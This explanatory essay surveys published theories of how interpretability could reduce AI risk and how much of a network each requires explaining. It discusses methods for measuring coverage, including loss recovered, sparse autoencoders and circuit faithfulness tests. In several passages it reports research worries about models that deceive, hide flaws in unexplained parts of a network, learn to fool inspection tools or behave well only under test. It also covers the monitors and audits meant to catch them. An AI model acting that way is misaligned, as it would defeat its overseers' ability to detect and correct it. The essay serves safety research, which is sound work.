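# How interpretability could reduce AI risk, and how much of a network each use requires us to understand

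## The published lists of uses for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by matching its internal parts to steps of an algorithm that people can understand. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. They also say that a strong concern for safety helps set the field apart. Many of its researchers worry that future AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended, hide that they are doing so, and be capable enough to do catastrophic harm.

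A theory of impact (sometimes called a "theory of change") explains, step by step, how a piece of research would reduce risk from AI. For example, researchers might examine a finished model and find signs of deception. The company would then withhold the model, preventing the harm it would have caused. Any of these steps can fail. The researchers may look in the wrong part of the model, or the company may release it anyway.

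Since 2019, several researchers have published lists of ways interpretability could reduce AI risk. These uses differ considerably in how much of a network we must explain for each use to work, which we can call explanatory coverage. It has four components: the share of the network's parts that an explanation covers, how closely it fits each part, the range of inputs for which it holds, and how reliably it holds. Nobody has yet produced an explanation of a large language model that is nearly complete on all four, so for every use we can ask what the unexplained remainder would have to contain for that use to fail.

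### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A language model turns text into these lists, passes them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input.

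AlexNet, an early image classifier that is tiny by current standards, has over 60 million weights. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, the computer scientist Jason Yosinski says that understanding the network would require some understanding of all 60 million. People don't set these weights by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce errors. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

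A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of both cats and cars. They therefore prefer to study features. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that stands for one thing, ideally one that a person can name. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If a network uses these extra directions for features, the features interfere with each other somewhat, but this does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

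A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that separates the features again by learning to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If *h* is the activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths, *f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then a reconstruction, *ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂. It is trained to make the difference between *h* and *ĥ* small, with a penalty for using many features at once. The list *f* is much longer than *h*, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that make an entry large and try to name that entry. The reconstruction error, *h* − *ĥ*, goes into the residual, which is the part of the network's behaviour that remains unexplained.

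A list of features doesn't show how they work together. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out one behaviour. Amodei describes one that Anthropic's researchers traced. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and the Texas feature and a feature for "capital" together activate one for Austin.

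Other tools don't use the inventory. A probe is a small classifier that detects a single property from the activations, often with just a weighted sum and a threshold. To build one, a researcher collects examples with and without the property (true and false statements, say), records the activations for each, and fits the weights that best separate the two sets. A steering vector changes the activations instead of reading them. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, describes a simple way to make one, which is to run the model on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and take the difference between the two sets of activations. Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers at Anthropic subtracted such a difference from the activations of their model Claude Sonnet 4.5,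 and the model then seemed to stop treating its safety tests as tests. They did this while explaining almost nothing about the rest of the network.

### From four uses to twenty

The earliest list is in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability group at OpenAI called the Clarity team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Hubinger found Olah's viewpoint valuable and wanted to share it with other researchers, few of whom held it. He warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation of what Olah believed.

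Hubinger lists Olah's four uses for interpretability in Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing, in which developers examine a model with every tool they have before releasing it. If it has learned the wrong thing, they discard it and try again. The second is deliberate design, in which engineers build systems from an understanding of why they work rather than by trial and error. The third is feedback on process, in which developers reward or penalise a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. The fourth is what Olah's circle calls microscope AI. Researchers train a model on a large body of data, never let it act in the world, and read out what it has learned so that people can use the knowledge themselves. Olah did not expect microscope AI to compete with AI systems that act, and put most of his hope in the other three uses.

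Hubinger does not rank these uses by how much of a network we must understand, but Olah's hopes for them depended on understanding a great deal of it. He wanted an audit to catch any problematic behaviour reliably, without having to "get lucky". He thought complete understanding was possible in principle, if people were willing to do the work of inspecting every neuron. He imagined a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code, perhaps as much code as the whole Linux kernel. Hubinger says auditing helps a lot as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. An ordinary flaw would be in the unexplained part of a network only by chance, but a deceptive model might deliberately hide one there.

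Robert Kirk, Flo Dorner and Tomáš Gavenčiak (2020) argued that interpretability would help mainly by strengthening other plans for alignment, and that researchers should therefore go through those plans and ask what each one needs from it. They also separated two kinds of need, which most later lists don't do. Some needs are research questions, which people have to answer only once and can answer slowly. Others are recurring tasks, such as checking whether a given AI will let its operators switch it off, and these require a method that takes little time and labor. A level of coverage that takes a team of specialists six months per model might be fine for a research question but useless for a recurring task.

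The best-known list is Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which collects the many arguments he had heard for why interpretability would reduce the risk of human extinction. Nanda, an interpretability researcher then working at Anthropic, stressed that it gave his personal opinion. The introduction refers to 19 arguments, but the page now has 20. The last is Tao Lin's proposal to use the length of the shortest explanation of a model's behaviour as a training signal. Nanda probably added it later, since his ratings cover only the other 19.

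Nanda's list includes all four of Olah's uses in some form. Deliberate design is the least recognisable, appearing mainly as a hoped-for change in the culture of machine learning. Most of the added uses concern training or social effects. Nanda splits training into several entries: better human feedback, oversight of systems that help to train their successors, interpretability tools inside the loss function (the score that training tries to lower), intervention partway through a training run, and an early check after which developers abandon runs that look bad. Among the social uses, companies might trust each other more if they could read each other's models, and regulators could write stricter rules if there were a test for compliance. A clear example of a model that seems aligned but is secretly deceptive might persuade sceptics or help to coordinate a slowdown. Nanda also has entries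 on forecasting, including the hope of predicting sudden jumps in what models can do. One entry is hardly a theory, just a rhetorical question about in what world understanding these systems would not be helpful.

Nanda's most important step on coverage was to divide auditing in two. A full audit checks a trained model for misalignment in general, and developers release the model only if they are confident that it is safe. The other kind checks only for deception. Nanda calls this "a much lower bar than fully auditing a model" and thinks it might require only the ability to look at random bits of the model and identify the features and circuits there. He describes it as a theory for worlds in which interpretability turns out harder than he hopes. Olah wanted audits that do not depend on luck, but here Nanda accepts some luck in exchange for a task that people might manage. Whether this is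 a good trade depends on how deception is laid out inside a network. A random sample will probably detect deception that leaves traces in many places, but it will probably miss deception that depends on a few rarely active parts, in which case the audit would need more than random sampling.

Nanda invited readers to score each entry out of ten, as a small discussion group he ran had already done. The group ranked the force multiplier first. This is the idea that interpretability speeds up alignment researchers' other work by letting them see why a model gives bad answers. Next came auditing for deception, full auditing, evidence for or against particular fears about AI, informed oversight, and intervening on training, in that order. Microscope AI, one of Olah's original four, came seventeenth of nineteen, above only regulation and cooperation between developers. Nanda calls the scores "very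 off-the-cuff hot takes", and a vote in one small group is weak evidence about what will work. It does suggest that uses requiring only a modest understanding of the network already appealed to people in 2022.

Full auditing was also the most controversial of the highly rated entries. Nanda was keen on it and doubted that a tool would keep working if used in training, because the model would learn to satisfy the tool without the problem being removed. He reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so even a very capable deceiver might be easy to catch by examining its internals. Others in the group suspected that a model that expects inspection could learn to hide deceptive reasoning. They preferred to use the tools early in training, while any deceiver is still unsophisticated, so that training never produces a sophisticated one.

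*How interpretability can be impactful*, a post from July 2022, sorted most of the ideas in Nanda's longlist into categories and developed them further. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) began as a critique of the longlist. Nanda later said that the list took him between one and three hours, that he thinks some entries are much more important than others, and that he had not tried hard to keep them from overlapping. He still argues that interpretability could help in many ways, and that researchers do better to keep several in mind than to reason backwards from one specific and fragile plan.

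### Lists that order the uses by their demands

Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, replied to Nanda within weeks with *Another list of theories of impact for interpretability* (13 April 2022). It has only seven entries and leaves out regulation, norms and forecasting. Barnes observes that the uses differ in how efficient interpretability has to be, how far it has to identify exactly what a model is thinking rather than broad properties of the thinking, and how reliable it has to be. She orders the entries roughly from the most demanding to the least.

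Microscope AI is at the top of Barnes's list, which seems right, since people who want to use a network's knowledge without running it must first extract all of that knowledge. The second use is as a component of a complete solution to alignment, by which Barnes means a set-up that would in theory reveal everything a model knows. The third is the full audit, where "full" means knowing everything the model is thinking.

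The fourth entry, relaxed adversarial training, is new. It addresses the worry that a model might behave well until it sees convincing proof that it is no longer in a test. Researchers may be unable to produce that proof themselves, for example if it is the answer to a problem that takes too much computing to solve. So they search over the model's internal beliefs about what it has seen, rather than over inputs, for any belief that would lead it to misbehave. To do this, they need to understand the part of the network that holds those beliefs and draw its boundary correctly. If they draw it too narrowly (Barnes's example is a belief about whether it is raining), they find nothing. They can also draw it too widely and include beliefs such as "the humans want me to do something that looks like betrayal", which trigger bad behaviour that means little. Understanding more of the rest of the network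 would not help with either error.

The next use down is the search for a "truthfulness direction", which Barnes takes from Collin Burns. For each question *i*, Burns writes two nearly identical statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no, so that exactly one of them is true. He records the model's activations *z* for each, takes the difference *c*ᵢ = *z*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *z*(*x*ᵢ⁻), and sorts the differences into two clusters. The subtraction removes most of what the two statements share, and the hope is that the main thing left is whether the model represents the statement as true. Nobody has to label the answers beforehand, so in principle the method could work on questions whose answers the model represents but people don't know. The method doesn't require understanding more of the network, but Barnes adds that more interpretability would raise confidence in the result by showing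 that the model computes this direction and uses it as a belief about truth.

The last two uses on the list require little understanding of the network. One is to get a rough idea of what kind of thinking a model does, enough to raise the chance of noticing deception, which corresponds to Nanda's lower bar. Barnes calls the other lobotomy. It involves roughly identifying which parts of a model do which sort of cognition, then keeping the parts that hold knowledge about the world and discarding those that pursue goals. A reader objected in the comments that solving a hard problem takes the same goal-directed planning as acting in the world. If so, the remaining model could recall what it already knew but could not discover anything, and the dangerous stage would come earlier, while the model was still making its discoveries. Lobotomy, the least demanding use on the list, may therefore be less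 useful than it seems.

*Impact stories for model internals* (2023) made coverage an explicit scale. The organiser of a session at the Alignment Workshop for AI Researchers, held that July and August, prepared its eleven stories as starting points for discussion and published them later. For each story, it asks how much human understanding the application needs, how much rigour or completeness it needs ("in terms of % model explained"), and whether it needs the model's internals at all or another method would do. Its example for rigour is the search for dangerous capabilities or for inputs that make a model misbehave. Finding one is valuable even if the method was a hack, but finding none proves little unless the search was extremely thorough.

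The word "internals" in the title is deliberate, because some of the stories don't require anyone to understand the model. In mechanistic anomaly detection, for instance, a system checks whether a model produced an answer by the same internal route as its usual answers. If a model that normally answers honestly instead picks what the user would like to hear, the system only has to detect a different route and pass the case to a person, without identifying what changed. The exercise also adds model editing and a story about communicating risk, in which showing how little anyone understands current models might usefully alarm people. That story comes with a warning that progress in interpretability might reassure them too much.

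Before the workshop session, a few safety researchers each named a different favourite use: one chose scientific understanding of the threats, one model editing and one auditing. The attendees, whom the organiser describes as a self-selected group, were most excited about auditing, making models unlearn things, anomaly detection, drawing out knowledge that a model does not report, and general scientific understanding. They liked anomaly detection, which is among the uses that require the least human understanding, more than the organiser had expected.

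### Two laboratories in 2025

The two most prominent recent statements come from inside AI companies. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, but in an April essay for the public and governments, Amodei argued that interpretability must mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the two statements appeared a month apart.

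His main use is an audit, a "brain scan" of a finished model that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the strengths and gaps in its abilities. Developers would scan the model, train it further to fix what they found, and scan it again. He adds uses that the earlier lists omit or barely mention. If developers could see inside a model, they might block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time, and they might chart what dangerous knowledge it has. Banks could use AI for mortgage decisions, which the law in some cases requires them to explain. He also raises the question of whether AI systems might be sentient. He recommends that governments make companies disclose how they test their models, and that they restrict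 chip exports to give interpretability more time to develop.

Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei describes as a medium-sized model, but he believes that even a small model may have a billion or more. If so, they had found at most 3 per cent, and this measures only the share of parts, one of the four components of coverage. Amodei still considers partial coverage useful, because each advance makes it possible to diagnose more. His goal for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". A scan that meets this goal can still miss the worst problem, and it is likely to miss one that the model has some reason to conceal.

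The other statement came from Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind in December 2025. The team wrote it to help other interpretability researchers choose projects. A companion post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced the team's turn away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team lists four theories of change. The first, which it calls the science of misalignment, is investigating whether a model that did something harmful was scheming, that is, pursuing hidden goals while pretending to be aligned, or merely confused. The second is helping other areas of safety research, for example by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. The third is watching a possibly untrustworthy model at work, with monitors that use little compute, to catch it before it does something egregious. The fourth is using a model's internals to influence what it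 learns in training.

The team chose the uses on this list by how much of a network each requires us to understand. It judges interpretability to be good at qualitative insight but "weak at being complete or precise", and says that it therefore selected theories that do not require high-confidence explanations. It describes this as a change from universal exoneration to narrow incrimination. Investigators stop trying to prove that a model would never do wrong, and instead collect enough evidence to settle one hypothesis about one incident. The list omits microscope AI, the full audit and the catalogue of everything a model is thinking. In his talk on the two posts, Nanda said that the field had become anchored on a few narrow theories of change, such as reverse engineering a whole model to be sure that it contains no deception. Three years earlier, he had listed the full audit himself, alongside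 a less demanding substitute.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, similarly proposes judging the whole field's results by the concrete decisions and interventions they make possible outside interpretability research. An explanation of 3 per cent of a model could pass that test even if an explanation of 90 per cent failed it.

### Six groups of uses

The lists contain about fifty entries in total, but many repeat the same idea under a different name. The entries fall into six groups, based on what someone would have to establish for the use to succeed.

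| Use | What somebody has to establish | Typical entries |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | That the model contains nothing dangerous anywhere | Knowing everything a model is thinking (Barnes); charting all dangerous knowledge and blocking all jailbreaks (Amodei) |
| Auditing | Whether a trained model has a hidden flaw, and which | Auditing for deception (Nanda); the auditing of finished models (Hubinger); the "brain scan" (Amodei) |
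| Alignment evaluation | How a model behaves when it does not take the situation for a test, or why it did one particular thing | Science of misalignment and suppressing awareness of tests (Google DeepMind); relaxed adversarial training (Barnes) |
| Monitoring | That something is wrong with this output, now | Cheap monitors (Google DeepMind); anomaly detection (*Impact stories*); a truthfulness direction (Barnes) |
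| Training | That a change to the model or its training makes it safer | Feedback on process (Hubinger); tools in the loss function (Nanda); lobotomy (Barnes) |
| Learning, forecasting and policy | What a network knows, what later ones will do, or what outsiders may rely on | Microscope AI (Hubinger); predicting sudden jumps, norms and regulation (Nanda); disclosure rules (Amodei) |

None of the lists gives enumeration its own heading. It usually appears as the strictest form of auditing, but it belongs in a separate group because it requires understanding far more of the network than other forms of auditing do. The dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) debates whether uses of this kind would require explaining something like 99 per cent of a model's performance, which nobody would require for a monitor.

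A few entries don't fit anywhere. The force multiplier, which Nanda's group liked best, helps by speeding up other uses, so it requires understanding as much of the network as whichever use it speeds up. Nanda's idea of training AI systems to interpret other AI systems is a way to increase coverage, but it leaves open how to use that coverage.

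## Measuring how much of a network has been explained

A claim that researchers have explained 90 per cent of a network could refer to any of the four components of explanatory coverage, and a high figure for one is little evidence of a high figure for the others. For example, some language models contain what researchers call the French neuron, which becomes active on French text. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a participant who had helped to study it said that the team had tested it only on EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and not on the Pile, a far more varied body of text.

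The explanation "this neuron is on when the text is French and off otherwise" covers one neuron. If the model has 10,000 neurons, the share of parts explained is 0.01 per cent, however good the explanation is. Closeness of fit depends on how much detail the explanation leaves out. This one gives the same value for every word of a French speech, but the neuron's activity probably rises and falls from word to word. The range of inputs is parliamentary French, since the team didn't check recipes, chat messages or computer code with French comments. Reliability concerns failures within that range. An explanation that is right for 97 sentences in 100 is fairly reliable, unless the other three have something in common that matters.

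Another participant doubted that the explanation fit the neuron well, because a model probably has many neurons that look like French neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job. If we used the explanation to predict the neuron's value and subtracted the prediction from the real value, the difference might contain much of what makes the neuron useful to the model. The researcher who had studied the neuron agreed that there are several French neurons, and that some matter far more than others.

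### Loss recovered

The most common measure of fit uses the model's loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the right word, and a loss of 7 to about 0.1 per cent.

To test an explanation of some part, researchers run the model three times on the same text. First they run it unaltered, which gives the model loss. Then they ablate the part, replacing its activity with a neutral value, which gives the baseline loss. Finally they replace its activity with whatever the explanation predicts and measure the loss again. The loss recovered is

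*f* = (baseline loss − loss with explanation) / (baseline loss − model loss).

If *f* is 0, the explanation does no better than the neutral value, and if *f* is 1, it does as well as the part itself. The same formula works for an explanation of a whole model, with a very crude predictor as the baseline, such as one based only on word frequency.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the model's loss is 2 and the loss with the explanation is 2.5. The explanation recovers 75 per cent with a baseline of 4, 90 per cent with a baseline of 7, and 95 per cent with a baseline of 12. So a more destructive ablation makes every explanation look better, and percentages from different baselines aren't comparable.

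Some of the best-known early results score poorly on this measure. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head, in the strict sense, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it, so after "Mr Dursley … Mr" it predicts "Dursley". One participant in the dialogue guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1 per cent of an explanation of these heads. Another asked how much of the loss would be accounted for if Python code that does strict induction replaced a head. The answer was perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, which a participant said was about right given earlier experiments. The heads also perform looser forms of induction, such as matching a longer run of words or handling words that the model splits into fragments.

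Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing had more success explaining a head in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. When earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers its probability, which the researchers call copy suppression. Tested on the full range of training text, their explanation accounted for 77 per cent of the head's effect. When they also restricted the signal that decides which earlier words the head looks at, keeping only the part they thought mattered, the figure fell to between 30 and 40 per cent. They also reportedly took random samples from the cases where the head helped most and found that almost all were variants of copy suppression. Their explanation therefore seems to hold over a wide range of inputs, but it is imprecise because they understand what the head does better than how it chooses where to look.

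The explanation of curve detectors (neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved lines) recovers about 50 per cent, by an informal estimate. All these figures date from 2023 or earlier and come from parts that researchers chose because they looked promising. An explanation of a random part of the same network would probably recover less.

### From loss to training compute

Even a very high percentage can be misleading, because most of the improvement over a crude baseline comes from simple patterns such as grammar and common phrases. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* pointed out that by this measure GPT-2 Small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over the baseline, although GPT-4 can do a great deal that GPT-2 Small can't. The participant's side of the argument therefore preferred to measure an explanation by the training compute needed to produce a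 model with the same loss.

We can work this out with some made-up but plausible numbers. Let the baseline loss be 7 and the model's loss 2, and suppose that loss falls with training compute *C* according to

*L* = 1.7 + 0.3 × (*C*/*C*₀)^−0.154,

where *C*₀ is the compute that went into the model we want to explain. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The constants are illustrative and don't describe any real model.

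An explanation that recovers a share *f* of the loss leaves a loss of 7 − 5*f*, which is 2.1 for 98 per cent. Setting 0.3 × (*C*/*C*₀)^−0.154 equal to 0.4 then gives *C*/*C*₀ = (4/3)^(−1/0.154), or about 0.15. The same calculation for other percentages gives the following.

| Loss recovered | Loss with the explanation | Training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2.5 | 0.2 per cent |
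| 98 per cent | 2.1 | 15 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 2.05 | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 2.005 | 90 per cent |

Because the exponent is small, each further reduction in loss takes much more compute than the last. In this example, the final 2 per cent of the loss takes 85 per cent of the compute. A "98 per cent" explanation might therefore omit everything a strong model learned during that part of training. A participant in the dialogue gave a similar figure for real models, estimating that anything below 98 per cent turns GPT-4 into roughly GPT-3.5, but said the numbers needed checking.

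A reply in the dialogue was that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. I think this weakens the case for the conversion but doesn't make the percentage a better measure. Two systems with the same loss can fail on quite different words, so an explanation that matches the loss of a model with 15 per cent of the compute might still include some of the crucial things. But we can't tell whether it does from an average over all words.

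One participant suggested measuring against a weaker model instead of a crude baseline. If the weaker model's loss is 2.5, an explanation with a loss of 2.1 recovers 80 per cent of the gap rather than 98, and one with a loss of 2.5 recovers nothing rather than 90. Another participant pointed out that this only rescales the same measurement. A more informative test would be to find a circuit that preserves 80 per cent of the large model's advantage over the weaker one on tasks that only the large model can do, such as hard multiple-choice questions. The participants expected this to be much harder than anything the field had done.

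### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

For a sparse autoencoder, the simplest measure is the reconstruction error relative to how much the activations vary, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / ‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. This measure weights error in every direction equally, but a small error in a direction that later layers depend on can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Researchers therefore also replace *h* with *ĥ* in the model and measure the loss.

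*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers did this with GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million entries, the loss rose to that of a model with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the illustrative curve above, that corresponds to about 97 per cent of the loss recovered, which would sound like near-complete success. In GPT-2 Small, reconstructions reduced performance by 10 per cent when researchers trained the autoencoders on text for one particular task, and by 40 per cent when they used the full range of text.

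A larger dictionary reduces the error but takes more compute to train, and in the extreme case it has one entry for every piece of data and explains nothing. Some researchers add an "error node" to their account of the network to hold whatever the dictionary misses. The account then matches the network's activations, but the contents of the node remain unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that the error has structure, since a simple linear function of the original activations predicts much of it. Current dictionaries may therefore be consistently missing the same kinds of structure. What they miss also depends on the training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one.

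Reconstruction error could be low even if nobody understood the features, because the test doesn't require anyone to describe them. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, proposes a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers would write down when each feature should activate, simulate its activity from that description, and put the simulated values into the model. The model's loss would then measure how good the written explanations are.

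### Tests for circuits

Researchers usually judge a circuit by three properties. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F*(*X*) the performance on the task when everything outside *X* is ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*), so the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** for every set *K* of parts in the circuit, *F*(*C* ∖ *K*) is close to *F*(*M* ∖ *K*), so removing the same parts does the same damage to both.
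- **Minimality:** for every part *v* of the circuit, there is some set *K* of other parts such that removing *v* from *C* ∖ *K* makes a clear difference.

Completeness matters when a network has backups. Suppose a model has two heads that can each do a job, and the circuit includes only one. The circuit is faithful but incomplete, because removing that head from both destroys the circuit's performance but not the model's. A full test would compare the circuit and the model after removing every possible set of the circuit's parts from both. The number of sets doubles with each part added to the circuit, so researchers can test only a sample for large circuits.

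The choice of ablation can also hide part of a circuit. In activation patching, researchers take two prompts that differ in one respect and swap activations between them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model must track whether a variable in a program is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations doesn't disturb the part of the circuit that copies the name. Activation patching therefore misses that part, even though the model can't do the task without it.

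Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is more demanding. Gao and colleagues set out its two conditions. If two values of a part mean the same thing according to the explanation, swapping one for the other must not affect performance. If a part is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its value with one from any other input must not affect performance either. For the French neuron, the first condition means that we could use its activity on one French sentence in place of its activity on any other without reducing performance. An explanation that ignores real differences between French sentences would fail.

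### Weight-sparse circuits

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found at OpenAI are among the most thoroughly explained so far. They trained new models on Python code, rather than interpreting an ordinary one, and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made it easier to trace what it did.

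Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that kept the task loss at 0.15 when every other part was frozen at its average activity over the training text. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

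The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another detects which type it is, and an attention head later copies the type to the place where the string closes. This explains the task nearly completely, but not everything the components do. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them do something this explanation doesn't cover. The components of another circuit, which decides how many brackets to close in a nested list, have 283 connections.

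Gao and colleagues also tested their explanation of the bracket circuit by using it to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close too many. The complete model made both mistakes, and the long list also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. A high percentage of loss recovered wouldn't have shown that the explanation could predict mistakes on new kinds of input.

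These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of the same ability, so the team doesn't expect to explain the most capable models this way. It has begun connecting sparse models to existing dense ones, so that changing an understood part of the sparse model produces the corresponding change in the dense one.

The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing. They meet its first condition only on some tasks, and the team found the second much harder to meet than the version that uses average values. The team argues that using averages is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into an unnatural state should usually harm its performance.

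### When the ablation changes the answer

The test might also give a good explanation a bad score, because any ablation puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. If two heads partly cancel each other, removing one leaves the other unopposed. Or a later part may compensate when an earlier one fails, making the earlier one look less important than it is. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued that good explanations could score badly for this reason. Another saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong about something important. We can't tell from the loss alone which of them is right in a given case.

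*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) provides better evidence that ablation can make a bad explanation look good. Drori repeated the OpenAI experiment with small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as before, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue an opening like "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The search had evidently built a mechanism out of the model's parts instead of finding one that the model used.

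Drori found the same problem in sensible tasks, where some parts had different roles in the circuit and in the original model. In one experiment the model had to choose the final pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The original model was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the circuits used that rule and failed on the same-gender sentences.

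Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, a step that rescales a list of activations to a standard size. Suppose 20 parts of the original model each contribute 1 unit towards the right answer, in a list of size 100. A circuit might keep only two of those parts. If deleting everything else shrinks the list to size 10, the rescaling makes those two count for as much as the original 20 did. When Drori fixed the scale at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the scale made the circuits generalise better in one model and worse in another, so it didn't solve the whole problem.

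Drori replaced deleted activity with zeros, whereas the OpenAI team used averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 parts for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The results count against the search method more than against sparse training. But a researcher who works on decomposing weights replied to Drori that averages have the same weakness, because in a large network one can get almost any result by choosing which parts to ablate so that their effects cancel. This directly challenges the OpenAI team's defence of averages.

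The same researcher suggested letting an adversary choose the ablations. The investigator decides which parts to keep, and the adversary, an optimiser, then ablates whichever of the other parts do the most damage, leaving the rest active. A circuit that works only because of a lucky combination of deletions would fail this test. The adversary has to choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, because if it chose separately for each input, it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

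Similar doubts apply to attribution graphs, the method behind Anthropic's account of how a model gets from Dallas to Austin. To make one, researchers replace parts of the model with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of several later layers. They then trace which features influenced one answer. The method works on large commercial models, but according to Gao and colleagues it doesn't fully explain which tokens attention heads attend to, and it needs a separate graph for each prompt because the general connections between features are noisy. Each graph therefore covers a very narrow range of inputs.

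*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers. In the Dallas example, it would show a direct link from Dallas to Austin when the model had gone through Texas. Checking that the transcoder's outputs match the model's can't rule this out in large models, though the toy result doesn't show that it happens there.

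### Explaining the weights themselves

Autoencoders and transcoders describe a network's activations. Several projects in 2026 have tried to explain its weights instead. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) samples nonzero weights at random, which avoids choosing promising cases.

They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions as guesses about when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a guess, they kept the weight only where the function applied and calculated the loss recovered. They also did the reverse, because a guess that applies almost everywhere would recover the loss without explaining anything. A weight passed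 if keeping it only where the function applied recovered at least 75 per cent of its effect, keeping it only where the function did not apply recovered at most 25 per cent, and the function applied to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
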